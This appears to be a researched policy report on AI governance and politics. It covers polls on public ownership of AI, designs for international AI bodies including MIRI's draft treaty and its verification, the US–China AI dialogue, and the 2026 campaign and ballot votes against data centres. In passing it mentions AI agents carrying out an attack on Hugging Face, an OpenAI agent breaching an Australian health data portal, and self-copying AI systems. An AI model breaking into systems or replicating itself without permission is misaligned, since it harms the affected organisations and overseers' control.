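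Republican support for Sanders's proposal fell from 59 to 48 per cent when the question named him. The overall drop of 5 points could be chance, since only part of the sample saw each version of the question. The party figures also need some caution. Without Sanders's name, Verasight reports support of 82 per cent among Democrats, 77 per cent among independents and 69 per cent overall. These figures are consistent only if Republicans made up about half the sample, or if many respondents were outside the three groups and much less supportive.

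Support is lower when people choose from a list of policies. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) let 1,000 adults select any of seven ideas. The most popular was taxing AI companies and data centres to pay every American a dividend, but only 39.9 per cent chose it. That proposal did not involve ownership, so people may like Sanders's fund for the money rather than the ownership.

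Full public ownership has at least some support on the left. People's Policy Project's *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026) describes a poll in which far more Democratic voters supported public ownership and operation of AI than opposed it. Support for public control of health care and the electricity grid was higher than for AI. The author commissioned the poll and favours public ownership, and Democratic voters are a sympathetic group.

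Distrust of the companies helps every proposal for government control or public ownership. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that 52 per cent of voters now consider Big Tech a greater threat to the country's future than big government, up from 35 per cent in 2019. But confidence in the government is also low, and it changes with the president. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54 per cent in 2024 to 74 per cent in February 2026, while the share among Republicans fell from 70 to 61 per cent.

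## International agreements and institutions

Even if the US government owned half of every American AI company, it would have no authority over laboratories in China. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). If only the United States and China paused, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Many in the movement therefore want an international body, but they disagree about whether it should inspect AI development, take it over or prohibit it.

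### Four designs

The most familiar model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material into weapons. It monitors more than 700 facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested a similar body for superintelligence. An AI inspectorate would visit data centres, test models and report violations, while companies went on building AI within agreed limits. Like the IAEA, it could not force a country to comply. The IAEA can report a violator to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China, the two leading AI countries, can each veto a response.

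Other proposals are modeled on CERN, the European laboratory whose member states share a particle collider that few of them could afford alone. A CERN for AI would pool computers and researchers, perhaps to study safety, and would give smaller countries access to the most advanced AI. It would have no authority over private companies, so on its own it would be another developer competing with them.

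*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a joint laboratory and a ban on its competitors. (Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI, the London campaign group.) Member states would order cloud companies to block any outside training run above about 10²⁴ operations, and would restrict exports of AI chips to countries that stayed out. The consortium would work in a heavily guarded facility with no internet connection, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. It would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that it could prove safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly build stronger models; otherwise it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Members would share the benefits, starting with scientific tools.

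The ban on competitors gives the consortium time to be careful. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, argue that a global cap on computing power would let it do research without being drawn into a race. But Hausenloy and colleagues concede that many separate groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one central laboratory. They also warn that outsiders who obtained the consortium's methods could use them to make ordinary models far more powerful. Whoever controlled the consortium would also control the world's only advanced AI. Forethought raises the same objection, on a smaller scale, to a single American project.

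MIRI proposes a treaty that would prohibit anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe to do so. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a less restrictive, conditional treaty that would allow supervised development but let auditors pause it if they find the risk unacceptable.

| Design | What the body could do | What companies could still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
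| Inspectorate, like the IAEA | Visit data centres, test models, report violations | Build frontier AI within agreed limits | Cannot enforce its findings |
| Joint laboratory, like CERN | Pool money, chips and researchers | Anything | Adds a developer and stops none |
| Single developer (MAGIC) | Build advanced AI under a legal monopoly | Build smaller models | Puts great power in one institution |
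| Prohibition (MIRI) | Track chips, approve mid-sized training runs, forbid larger ones | Run existing models and train small ones | Needs the most verification and the most consent |

### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues drafted their treaty article by article. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its founding members, would govern it. Other countries could join the treaty, but would sit on the council only if both founding members agreed. A technical body would do the daily work, and either founding member could veto its decisions.

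The core of the treaty is a set of limits on training.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Developer submits code and data in advance and uses only approved techniques; an American and a Chinese inspector must both consent in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited, unless the technical body makes an exception, for example for medical technology |
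| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ operations | Prohibited |

These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill starts at a level ten times higher. Under the lower limits, people could keep using existing chatbots, but companies could hardly improve them. MIRI would rather limit what models can do than how much computing goes into them, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

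Governments would have to know where the chips are to enforce the limits. Within 120 days, each member would find every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and place it in a facility that inspectors can visit. The owners would still own their chips and could use them remotely. Inspectors would also monitor chip factories, and members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty. Scher and colleagues think smaller groups can safely go unmonitored because a developer with 16 H100s would need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

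That holds only if training methods stop improving. The computing power needed to reach a given ability has fallen to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a limit that starts at 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year and to less than one after three, and inspectors would then be looking for single machines. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as the design of better AI chips. Members could not let anyone fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific uses such as drug discovery or self-driving cars would stay legal.

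Countries that refused would first face sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. If those failed, any member could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyber-sabotage, seizing chips and bombing data centres. It would have to state publicly its targets and its conditions for stopping, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The same measures would apply to a country that left the treaty and tried to build superintelligence. A country leaving the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

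Scher and colleagues cite the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but admit that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, built nuclear weapons and survived the sanctions. Force is a credible threat against a small state without nuclear weapons, though such a state would not have promised not to retaliate. It is much less credible against the treaty's two founders, the United States and China. The council acts only by consensus, so either founder could block a finding against itself, and the other could then respond only with sabotage or war. Between these two countries, the treaty would therefore depend on the same mutual threat of sabotage that *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al.) describes.

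### What inspectors could verify today

The largest data centres are easy to find, because they use as much electricity as a small city and satellites can detect their power lines and waste heat. Smaller ones are harder to find, and Scher and colleagues expect them to be registered much later.

| Cluster size (H100s) | Time needed to reach 10²⁴ operations | How easy to find | When registered |
|---|---|---|---|
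| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Fairly easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Probably hard | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Hard | Year 2 |

The last row does not fit the treaty's 120-day deadline. Smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, which also makes the count harder. Sales records, interviews with technicians and rewards for owners who come forward would locate some of these chips, and whistleblowers might reveal others.

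Once inspectors find a chip, they still need to know what it is doing, because the draft allows running a finished model but not training a large new one. With 2025 methods, chips have to exchange far more data to train a model than to run one, so inspectors could permit only slow cables between chips. They could also make the operator repeat a declared task and compare the results. But today's chips are not secure enough to be checked remotely, and Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop chips that are. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site or the chips would have to be switched off.

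Checking that a finished model is not doing something dangerous is harder still. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues concentrated on preventing new training because they did not think that running existing models could contribute much to the creation of superintelligence. They wrote that once a model can cause a catastrophe or do much of AI research by itself, governments will have to control its use as well, with more intrusive methods. The attack on Hugging Face has made that problem more urgent, since the agents that carried it out were finished models. A treaty signed now on the terms of the 2025 draft would allow such models to keep running.

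Verifying the ban on research would depend mostly on monitoring researchers. The leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. American and Chinese officials could interview them, track their job changes and place auditors in high-risk organisations. A large secret programme would need many such people, and some might reveal it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers working on a new approach with ordinary computers would probably escape notice.

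### Cheating

Critics of a treaty usually object that China would break it. Advocates reply that China would have no reason to want a superintelligence that nobody can control, and that it could not hide a project big enough to matter. The second reply is stronger because it does not require Chinese leaders to share MIRI's fears.

A government that secretly trained a model with 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the treaty's limit, would need about 32 years with 1,000 H100s. With 10,000 it would need just over three years, in a building that intelligence agencies could probably locate. With 100,000 it would need about four months, but a site that size is very hard to hide. Small violations are therefore easier to conceal than large ones. However, a government could save most of this time by starting from an existing model or discovering a better training method, which is why the bans on further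 training and on research matter so much.

The draft's rules for surprise inspections are weak because they let China and the United States veto inspections on their own territory. A suspicious member can request an inspection, and the inspected country must open the site within 24 hours, but only after the council approves the request by consensus. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI modelled this procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. The draft could adopt that rule only with a larger council. In the meantime, a veto would at least be informative, since a country with nothing to hide would have less reason to use one.

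### Surveillance and capture

Critics on the right see enforcement itself as the greater danger. An opinion piece in Dossier says MIRI wants America to join China in "a complete tyranny over the AI ecosystem", citing chip monitoring and research limits as evidence. It also predicts that a halt would hand the future to China, although a treaty would also stop China's development if China complied.

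Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the treaty's powers, but they think the present course is more likely to end in tyranny. They argue that if a company learns to control a superintelligence, between one and ten people might command the most powerful technology in history. They add that the American government already inspects nuclear plants, restricts exports and keeps some nuclear research secret. Few private individuals own 16 H100s, so most people would never be inspected.

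Researchers would notice the treaty far more. A computer scientist could go to prison for publishing an idea, even one she had without government money or secret information. American law has treated some nuclear knowledge that way since 1946, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether this violates the right to free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case. A ban on AI research would affect many more people and almost certainly reach the court.

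A central body could also be captured by the people it is supposed to restrain or by a single government. Yann LeCun's fear of centralised control applies most directly to MAGIC, since an institution that builds advanced AI is worth capturing. MIRI's council would be a less attractive target because it would build nothing, and neither founder could loosen the limits without the other. But the two could agree to exempt themselves from the limits. The technical body may grant exceptions for any activity it considers safe, and no other country could overrule the founders if they allowed a joint military project. They are also not an obvious choice to act on the world's behalf, since both came well behind the European Union when Pew asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI.

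### Working for a treaty without expecting one

Scher and colleagues say that no government is ready to sign the treaty. As of mid-2025, neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to do so, and the United States would have to give up its technological lead. Delay makes a treaty harder to carry out, because every year there are more chips to find and perhaps secret facilities too. MIRI still considers a treaty the only acceptable answer. Other safety advocates would welcome one but spend their time on state laws or audits.

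An invented example shows how both positions can be reasonable. Suppose a campaign would raise the chance of a treaty by 5 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 50 per cent, and thinks a treaty would cut it to 10 per cent, would expect the campaign to reduce the risk by 2 points (5 per cent of 40). Few state laws could do as much. Someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent, and thinks a treaty would cut it to 1 per cent, would expect a reduction of only 0.2 points, which a modest law might match. The more people doubt that companies can make superintelligence safe, the more reason they have to pursue an unlikely treaty. There is a separate and more bitter dispute over whether they also need a fallback, such as a safety-minded company at the frontier.

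Treaty supporters can also work in stages, as arms-control negotiators have usually done. In MIRI's plan, the United States and China would first jointly declare which uses of AI they will avoid and begin tracking chips. They would then set up secure channels between officials and notify each other of large training runs. They would negotiate limits only in the third stage. The early steps would be useful even if the later ones never came. A crisis might make leaders want a complete treaty text at short notice.

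### Red lines and the letter from company staff

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly's high-level week, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used to do, and to enforce those limits. Possible examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and building systems that copy themselves without permission. The call left the choice of limits to governments, which made it easy to sign, as was the superintelligence statement a month later.

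A red line forbids a use or an ability, whereas MIRI's limits restrict the amount of computing. Red lines would cost companies much less, since they could keep training larger models until they came near a line. But companies might not discover that a model can copy itself until they have built it, and a government cannot detect that ability by satellite. Enforcing red lines therefore requires inspectors with access to the models as well as the buildings.

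Some AI company staff also published an open letter in July 2026, titled "Pacing the Frontier", two months before Dario Amodei of Anthropic used nearly the same phrase in his call for a global slowdown. The attitude of staff matters more to a treaty than to most laws, because inspectors would interview them and they would know about a secret training run. China's researchers would have to be as willing to speak, at far greater personal risk, so MIRI's draft offers whistleblowers and their families asylum.

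### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China, which would have to lead any treaty, began with a much smaller agreement when President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. They agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to create a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council calls them the "AI Dialogue". The American name overstates the focus on superintelligence, since President Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI.

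The announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not define which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. But he points out that each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents. The United States has no national law requiring this, only state laws such as those of California and Illinois. Third countries would need warnings too. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, and a channel between the United States and China would not oblige anyone to tell Australia about such an incident.

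On 10 or 11 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described broader aims, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Sharing these practices would bring the dialogue a little closer to an inspectorate, although neither country would test the other's models.

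After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In 2024 President Biden and Xi had agreed only that humans would control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the new agreement goes further if both countries understand it the same way. It is also the nearest they have come to a red line. But "involved" could mean that an officer makes the decision or that he has a few seconds to approve a machine's choice, and neither side has proposed a way to check. Trump said that he and Xi would create some common safety mechanisms (TVN24, *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*), but he did not describe them.

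China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Days before the meeting, Washington had further restricted China's access to AI technology, and Beijing had threatened countermeasures. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists those curbs among several threats to the improved relationship. The curbs also move policy away from MIRI's proposed treaty, which would let China buy AI chips freely in return for opening its data centres to inspectors. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

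On paper, the two governments have started on the first two stages of MIRI's plan, with a declaration of sorts and the promise of a hotline. They have not agreed to tell each other about large training runs, let alone to limit them. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He said China is behind but near enough to think it can catch up. China therefore has little reason to accept a freeze that would keep it behind, and the United States has little reason to give up its lead.

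### The race with China in the polls

American polls on the race with China seem to contradict each other.

| Poll | What people were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute/YouGov, September 2023 | Restricting how powerful AI models can become, at the risk of falling behind China | 67% for, 14% against |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Which matters more: developing AI safely and responsibly, or staying ahead of the rest of the world | 73% safety, 23% staying ahead |
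| CBS News/YouGov, September 2026 | Whether the United States must develop AI faster than China | Most say yes |

The two polls from 2026 finished within days of each other, so events can't explain the difference, but their questions can. Reuters and Ipsos made people choose between safety and leadership, whereas CBS News let them say that America must be faster than China without giving anything up. If the two samples were alike, at least 23 per cent of Americans would hold both views, because 73 per cent and a majority add up to more than 123 per cent. Those people's views are consistent, because they want both safety and leadership but would choose safety if they had to.

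The rival named in the question also matters. Reuters and Ipsos asked about "the rest of the world", which includes Britain and Japan, and losing to them would frighten few Americans. The pollsters might have found less support for safety if they had named China. The AI Policy Institute named China in five differently worded questions in 2023, and a majority rejected the argument for racing each time, Vox reported. But the institute favours caution, and it asked before people had heard three more years of warnings about Chinese AI. Most Americans would probably accept some risk of falling behind for the sake of safety, but how much is unknown, because no result in the table distinguishes a lead that shrinks by a month from one that disappears.

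A treaty would change the choice, because China would have to slow down too. Pollsters have seldom asked Americans about that option directly. The closest evidence is the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, which asked who should decide how advanced AI develops. International scientific organisations came first. That suggests the public does not object to international oversight in principle, but it gives little indication of whether people would support a council of the American and Chinese governments, or letting Chinese inspectors into a data centre in Texas. A useful poll would describe those terms and then ask whether people thought China would comply, since those who doubt it may think the United States would lose the race under a treaty too.

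Support for a treaty would also depend on what it prohibited, since few Americans want AI stopped completely. MIRI's draft would allow existing AI but ban most improvements to general-purpose models, possibly for decades. An inspectorate that let development continue more slowly would be closer to what most Americans say they want, but it would leave companies free to keep working towards superintelligence, which MIRI wrote its treaty to prevent.

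## The campaign against data centres

Under MIRI's treaty, inspectors would visit data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI, to check what the chips are doing. Many Americans object to the buildings themselves because of electricity bills, water use, noise and lost farmland. In 2026, those complaints won more votes than any other cause in AI politics. Members of the AI safety movement disagree about whether to join the campaign against data centres, since it has little to do with extinction.

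### From county boards to Congress

Local opposition was growing well before politicians in Washington paid attention. Data Center Watch, run by the AI security company 10a Labs, tracks the projects that opponents have blocked or delayed. WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) puts their value at $64 billion between May 2024 and March 2025, and $98 billion from March to June 2025 alone. The increase is partly due to the building boom, which gave more people something to oppose. Republican-leaning states such as Georgia and Indiana led the opposition. In November 2025 two Democrats won seats on the commission that regulates Georgia's electricity utility, and one of them, Peter Hubbard, said voters had raised data centres almost as often as the cost of living.

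Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the national campaign to Black-led groups in Memphis that challenged pollution from a facility owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. It places the campaign in a longer struggle over who profits from industry and who lives near it.

By June 2026 the United States had 710 data centres operating and another 1,062 planned, according to Cleanview, a research firm cited by Reuters (2026). Data centres used about 4.4 per cent of American electricity in 2023, a share that could double or triple by 2028. Yet *Data center battles started in the states. Now it’s Congress under siege* (East Idaho News, 2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service found little evidence in May that data centres were affecting electricity rates nationwide. Some households may still be paying more, because state and local regulators set rates and a local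 increase may not show up in a national average.

### Moratoriums with different exits

On 25 March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop anyone from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes "comprehensive AI legislation" that explicitly lifts the ban. WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze* lists what that legislation would have to cover, including federal oversight of AI systems, job losses, utility bills and union labour on construction sites. Sanders said AI could affect "our very survival as human beings on this planet".

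Most lawmakers in both parties rejected the proposed moratorium on AI data centres, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026). Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, agreed with the interior secretary that it meant waving a "surrender flag" to China. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said it would eliminate hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs.

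Governors moved faster than Congress. In July Kathy Hochul of New York ordered a one-year halt to data-centre construction. In August Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican who had supported expansion, also announced a pause. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026) calls it a statewide moratorium, while TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) describes a much narrower measure, a freeze on several pending projects until an audit. Abbott still lost in November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who wants an immediate moratorium.

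On 11 November Senator Josh Hawley listed a moratorium among five things Senate Republicans should do before losing their majority. He was the first Republican senator to ask for one, according to a Washington Examiner report reposted on VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley* page. The Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that leading and incoming House Democrats made the same demand six days later.

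| Who | What would stop | What would end the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez | Building or upgrading AI data centres nationwide | A comprehensive AI law |
| Hochul, New York | Construction statewide | One year passing |
| Abbott, Texas | Pending projects | An audit |
| Senator Raphael Warnock, for Georgia | Construction statewide | For each project, proof that it won't raise bills or pollute, and no secret deals |
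| Hawley | Data centres nationwide | A law guaranteeing no rate increases |

The last column matters most to anyone who fears superintelligence. Hawley has investigated OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but his moratorium would end with a deal on electricity prices, and much of that deal is already drafted in bills. He and Senator Richard Blumenthal have a bill that would make data centres bring their own power supply. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio proposed another that would have made technology companies pay for the power plants they need. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reports that the Senate blocked Husted's bill, though President Trump had said he would sign it.

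Some conservatives object to any halt. Townhall's *Republican Senator Josh Hawley Has Called for a Nationwide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) accuses Hawley of trading long-term growth for votes and blames high bills on the politicians who failed to modernise the grid.

### How opinion turned

In March 2025 most voters liked data centres. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) shows that they quickly changed their minds. The ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of October 2026 found that two-thirds of adults opposed new data centres.

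| Poll | Question in brief | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research, March 2025 | Building data centres across the United States | 65% | 14% |
| Change Research, December 2025 | The same | 45% | 42% |
| Change Research, April 2026 | The same | about 36% | 53% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, June 2026 | Building them rapidly is mainly a good thing | 33% | 64% |
| New York Times/Siena, September 2026 | Building AI data centres in the United States | 34% | 61% |
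| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | Building new ones in the United States | 30% | 66% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | Building a new one in your community | – | 72% |

In the ABC poll, 81 per cent of Democrats and 58 per cent of Republicans opposed data centres in their area, as did 78 per cent of people in rural areas, where developers plan most of the new sites. The Pulse of NH reports that the main exception was Republicans in Trump's MAGA movement, 53 per cent of whom supported building more data centres nationally.

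Fear of AI doesn't explain most of the shift. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that the share of Americans who opposed a data centre in their area rose from 49 to 61 per cent between March and July 2026, while the share who thought the government did too little to regulate AI stayed at 68 per cent. When Change Research left AI out of its question, opposition was only four points lower. In the New York Times/Siena poll, 32 per cent named water or the environment as their biggest worry and 21 per cent named the effect on local communities and resources. Another 18 per cent named distrust or dislike of AI and 10 per cent named AI regulation, according to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026), so at most 28 per cent had AI itself chiefly in mind.

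Electricity bills may also matter less than politicians assume. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes polling in which Americans cared more about how a data centre would affect life in their community than about electricity prices. If that is right, Hawley's guarantee would leave many opponents unsatisfied.

Still, many people seem to dislike the whole build-out, not just data centres near them, perhaps because they resent the companies behind it. In the ABC poll, opposition to data centres in the country as a whole was just 6 points lower than opposition to them in the respondent's own community.

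### Counting the ballots of 3 November

In November, communities in ten states voted directly on data centres, and nearly all of them voted against. Published counts differ on how many.

| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Ballot questions with complete counts | 44 of 45 against data centres |
| Ohio Capital Journal | Measures nationwide | 44 against, 1 for, 2 still counting |
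| Bloomberg | Cities | 43 voted for restrictions |
| National Law Review | Local measures on 3 November | 40 of 41 against |
| Ballotpedia | Measures on ballots throughout 2026 | 46 of 47 decided went against |

The first two rows are evidently the same tally. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter issue *AISN #85* left out two measures that officials had not finished counting. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* reports the Ohio Capital Journal's figures, which include them. Ballotpedia's total, which Chen (2026) gives in *Election results 2026*, is higher because it covers the whole year.

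Bloomberg, in a story carried by NDTV Profit, counted places instead of questions. The two methods give different totals in Ohio, where WOWO reports that 18 communities voted, while FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consultancy that counted 21 restrictions. The totals differ by three because voters in the city of Wilmington answered four separate questions about zoning. Counting Wilmington only once would reduce the national total from 44 questions to 41 places, not Bloomberg's 43, so Bloomberg probably worked from a slightly different list. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) must have done so too.

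Some measures asked voters to permit data centres rather than limit them. A tracker cited in Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* showed that voters passed all 33 proposed limits and refused 11 of 13 requests for permission, again making 44 results against data centres. In every count that gives a total, about 98 per cent of the decided measures went against data centres. The one clear exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, which declined to require public hearings for large industrial projects.

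Many of the measures are modest. The most common type, especially in the Midwest, caps a site's power demand, typically at 25 megawatts. Others pause approvals for as little as 180 days. The Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard, however, passed outright bans with 76 and 77 per cent of the vote, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports that one Kansas community banned the most water-intensive facilities for ten years.

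Capital B puts the combined vote against data centres at 77 per cent. The communities that voted are not a random sample, since more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives in places where opponents had already organised. But the result is close to what pollsters find when they ask about local construction, so respondents evidently meant what they said. An opposition group, Data Center Resistance, says the industry and its allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. If that is even roughly right, opposition to data centres has persisted despite the kind of one-sided campaign that changed Californians' answers about SB 1047.

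### Whether blocking buildings slows frontier AI

The Center for AI Safety welcomed the results but doubts that they will prevent a catastrophe. It argues that if some states refuse data centres, companies will build in others, or abroad if the whole country refuses. Engineers can also make models more capable without more computing power by improving the algorithms, so AI might become dangerous before a shortage of data centres holds it back. The group therefore wants laws that regulate AI development itself.

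So far the evidence on local bans supports this view. Tom's Hardware reports that more than 300 bans had delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to bring 38 gigawatts into operation by 2027. The delayed capacity is about 6 per cent of that total, which the industry would make up in about a month if capacity were doubling every year.

The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) reports that public opposition has stalled or blocked over $100 billion in projects. However, a developer that abandons one county may build the same project in another, and the total doesn't show how often that happens. State law often protects projects that officials have already approved, and the National Law Review's lawyers expect new limits to make existing sites more valuable. Such limits could therefore give the companies that already have the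 most capacity an advantage over newcomers.

The 25-megawatt caps would not prevent serious AI development either. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are already seeking small sites of 20 to 30 megawatts. At a rough estimate of 1.5 kilowatts per H100 chip, including its share of the server and cooling, a 25-megawatt site could run more than 16,000 chips. By the figures in MIRI's draft treaty, they could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the treaty's upper limit, in less than a day.

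A national moratorium would slow AI progress more. Suppose algorithms keep improving threefold a year, as MIRI's researchers estimate, and companies would otherwise double their computing power every year. Progress would then multiply by six each year without a moratorium, and by three with one that completely stopped the growth in computing power, so three years of progress would take almost five. The actual delay could be longer, because researchers need computers to test better algorithms, or shorter, because companies could build in other countries or move chips from serving customers to training.

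The Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill could therefore gain a couple of years, which many in the movement would consider a lot, whereas a patchwork of town bans would gain weeks. Investors seem to expect something in between. Newcomer's *The Blue Tsunami Is a Victory for Democracy* reports that shares in AI infrastructure and chip companies fell two days after the election because large data centres looked likely to cost more to build. Politico judged that the results were unlikely to halt construction but could make it more expensive, according to The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (2026).

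### The allies and their motives

The campaign has brought safety advocates into contact with people they rarely met before. The coalition group Humans First called a day of protest against data centres for 18 July, in states from Alabama to Idaho, with the support of the right-wing politician Marjorie Taylor Greene. The New Republic's *And Now, MAGA—and MTG, Even!—Have Joined the Anti–Data Center Movement* reports that, in the days before the protest, the investor Marc Andreessen promoted a claim that the group was secretly socialist. The thread containing the claim also cited an article alleging that effective altruists had infiltrated the right.

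According to Texas Public Radio, Steve Bannon belongs to the populist right, which worries that the corporations Trump has befriended could damage the American economy. This worry is about who holds power and who has a job, so proof that superintelligence was safe would not remove it. Such proof might even strengthen it, since a machine that reliably obeyed its owners would replace workers more easily.

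Brendan Steinhauser's concerns are closer to the safety movement's. He helped to build the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009, and managed a Senate campaign for John Cornyn of Texas. He now heads the Alliance for Secure AI, which lobbies, organises volunteers and tries to persuade Republicans that AI needs guardrails. His wife, Randan, leads its Faith Coalition. She told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, that she became involved after learning that humans might lose control of superintelligence. Her religion also motivates her. She believes God made humans in his image, and asks whether believers therefore have a "moral obligation to stand up and fight for humanity".

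The Steinhausers are Catholics, and Pope Leo XIV has issued an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching), *Magnifica Humanitas*, on humanity in the age of AI. The Center for AI Safety devoted an issue of its newsletter to it, and Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reported in 2025 that the Pope's AI adviser had backed the call to prohibit superintelligence. The encyclical covers much more than extinction. Someone who objects to superintelligence because it would diminish human beings may want to keep a ban that a safety researcher would lift once engineers had solved the control problem.

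Unions are less dependable allies on data centres than on AI in general. Actors and taxi drivers want protection from being replaced, but TechRadar reports that unions have generally favoured data centres because construction brings steady, well-paid work. Sanders may have included his condition about union labour to win them over. Farmers have other reasons to join the campaign. Angela Huffman of Farm Action, who helped organise a successful ban in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, says she does not oppose AI in general, only an industry that ignores local people.

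### Whether to join

Supporters of joining the campaign can point out that data centres solve the movement's oldest political problem, which is that voters who fear AI seldom vote on it. No Democratic campaign advert mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in the 2026 cycle, according to ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli report that draws on Politico. The report attributes the regulation camp's success to turning an abstract fear of extinction into everyday worries about jobs, children's safety and, above all, data centres. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, although even more named other issues.

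The Steinhausers defend data-centre protests as a way to build a coalition that will later support regulating superintelligence. Shapira, who thinks AI is likely to cause a catastrophe soon, doubts that this incremental work will pay off in time. He also fears that AI safety is becoming a Democratic cause, and declared himself a Republican partly to counter that. Brendan Steinhauser agrees that this is a danger, but thinks Hawley and Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, show that the movement can stay bipartisan.

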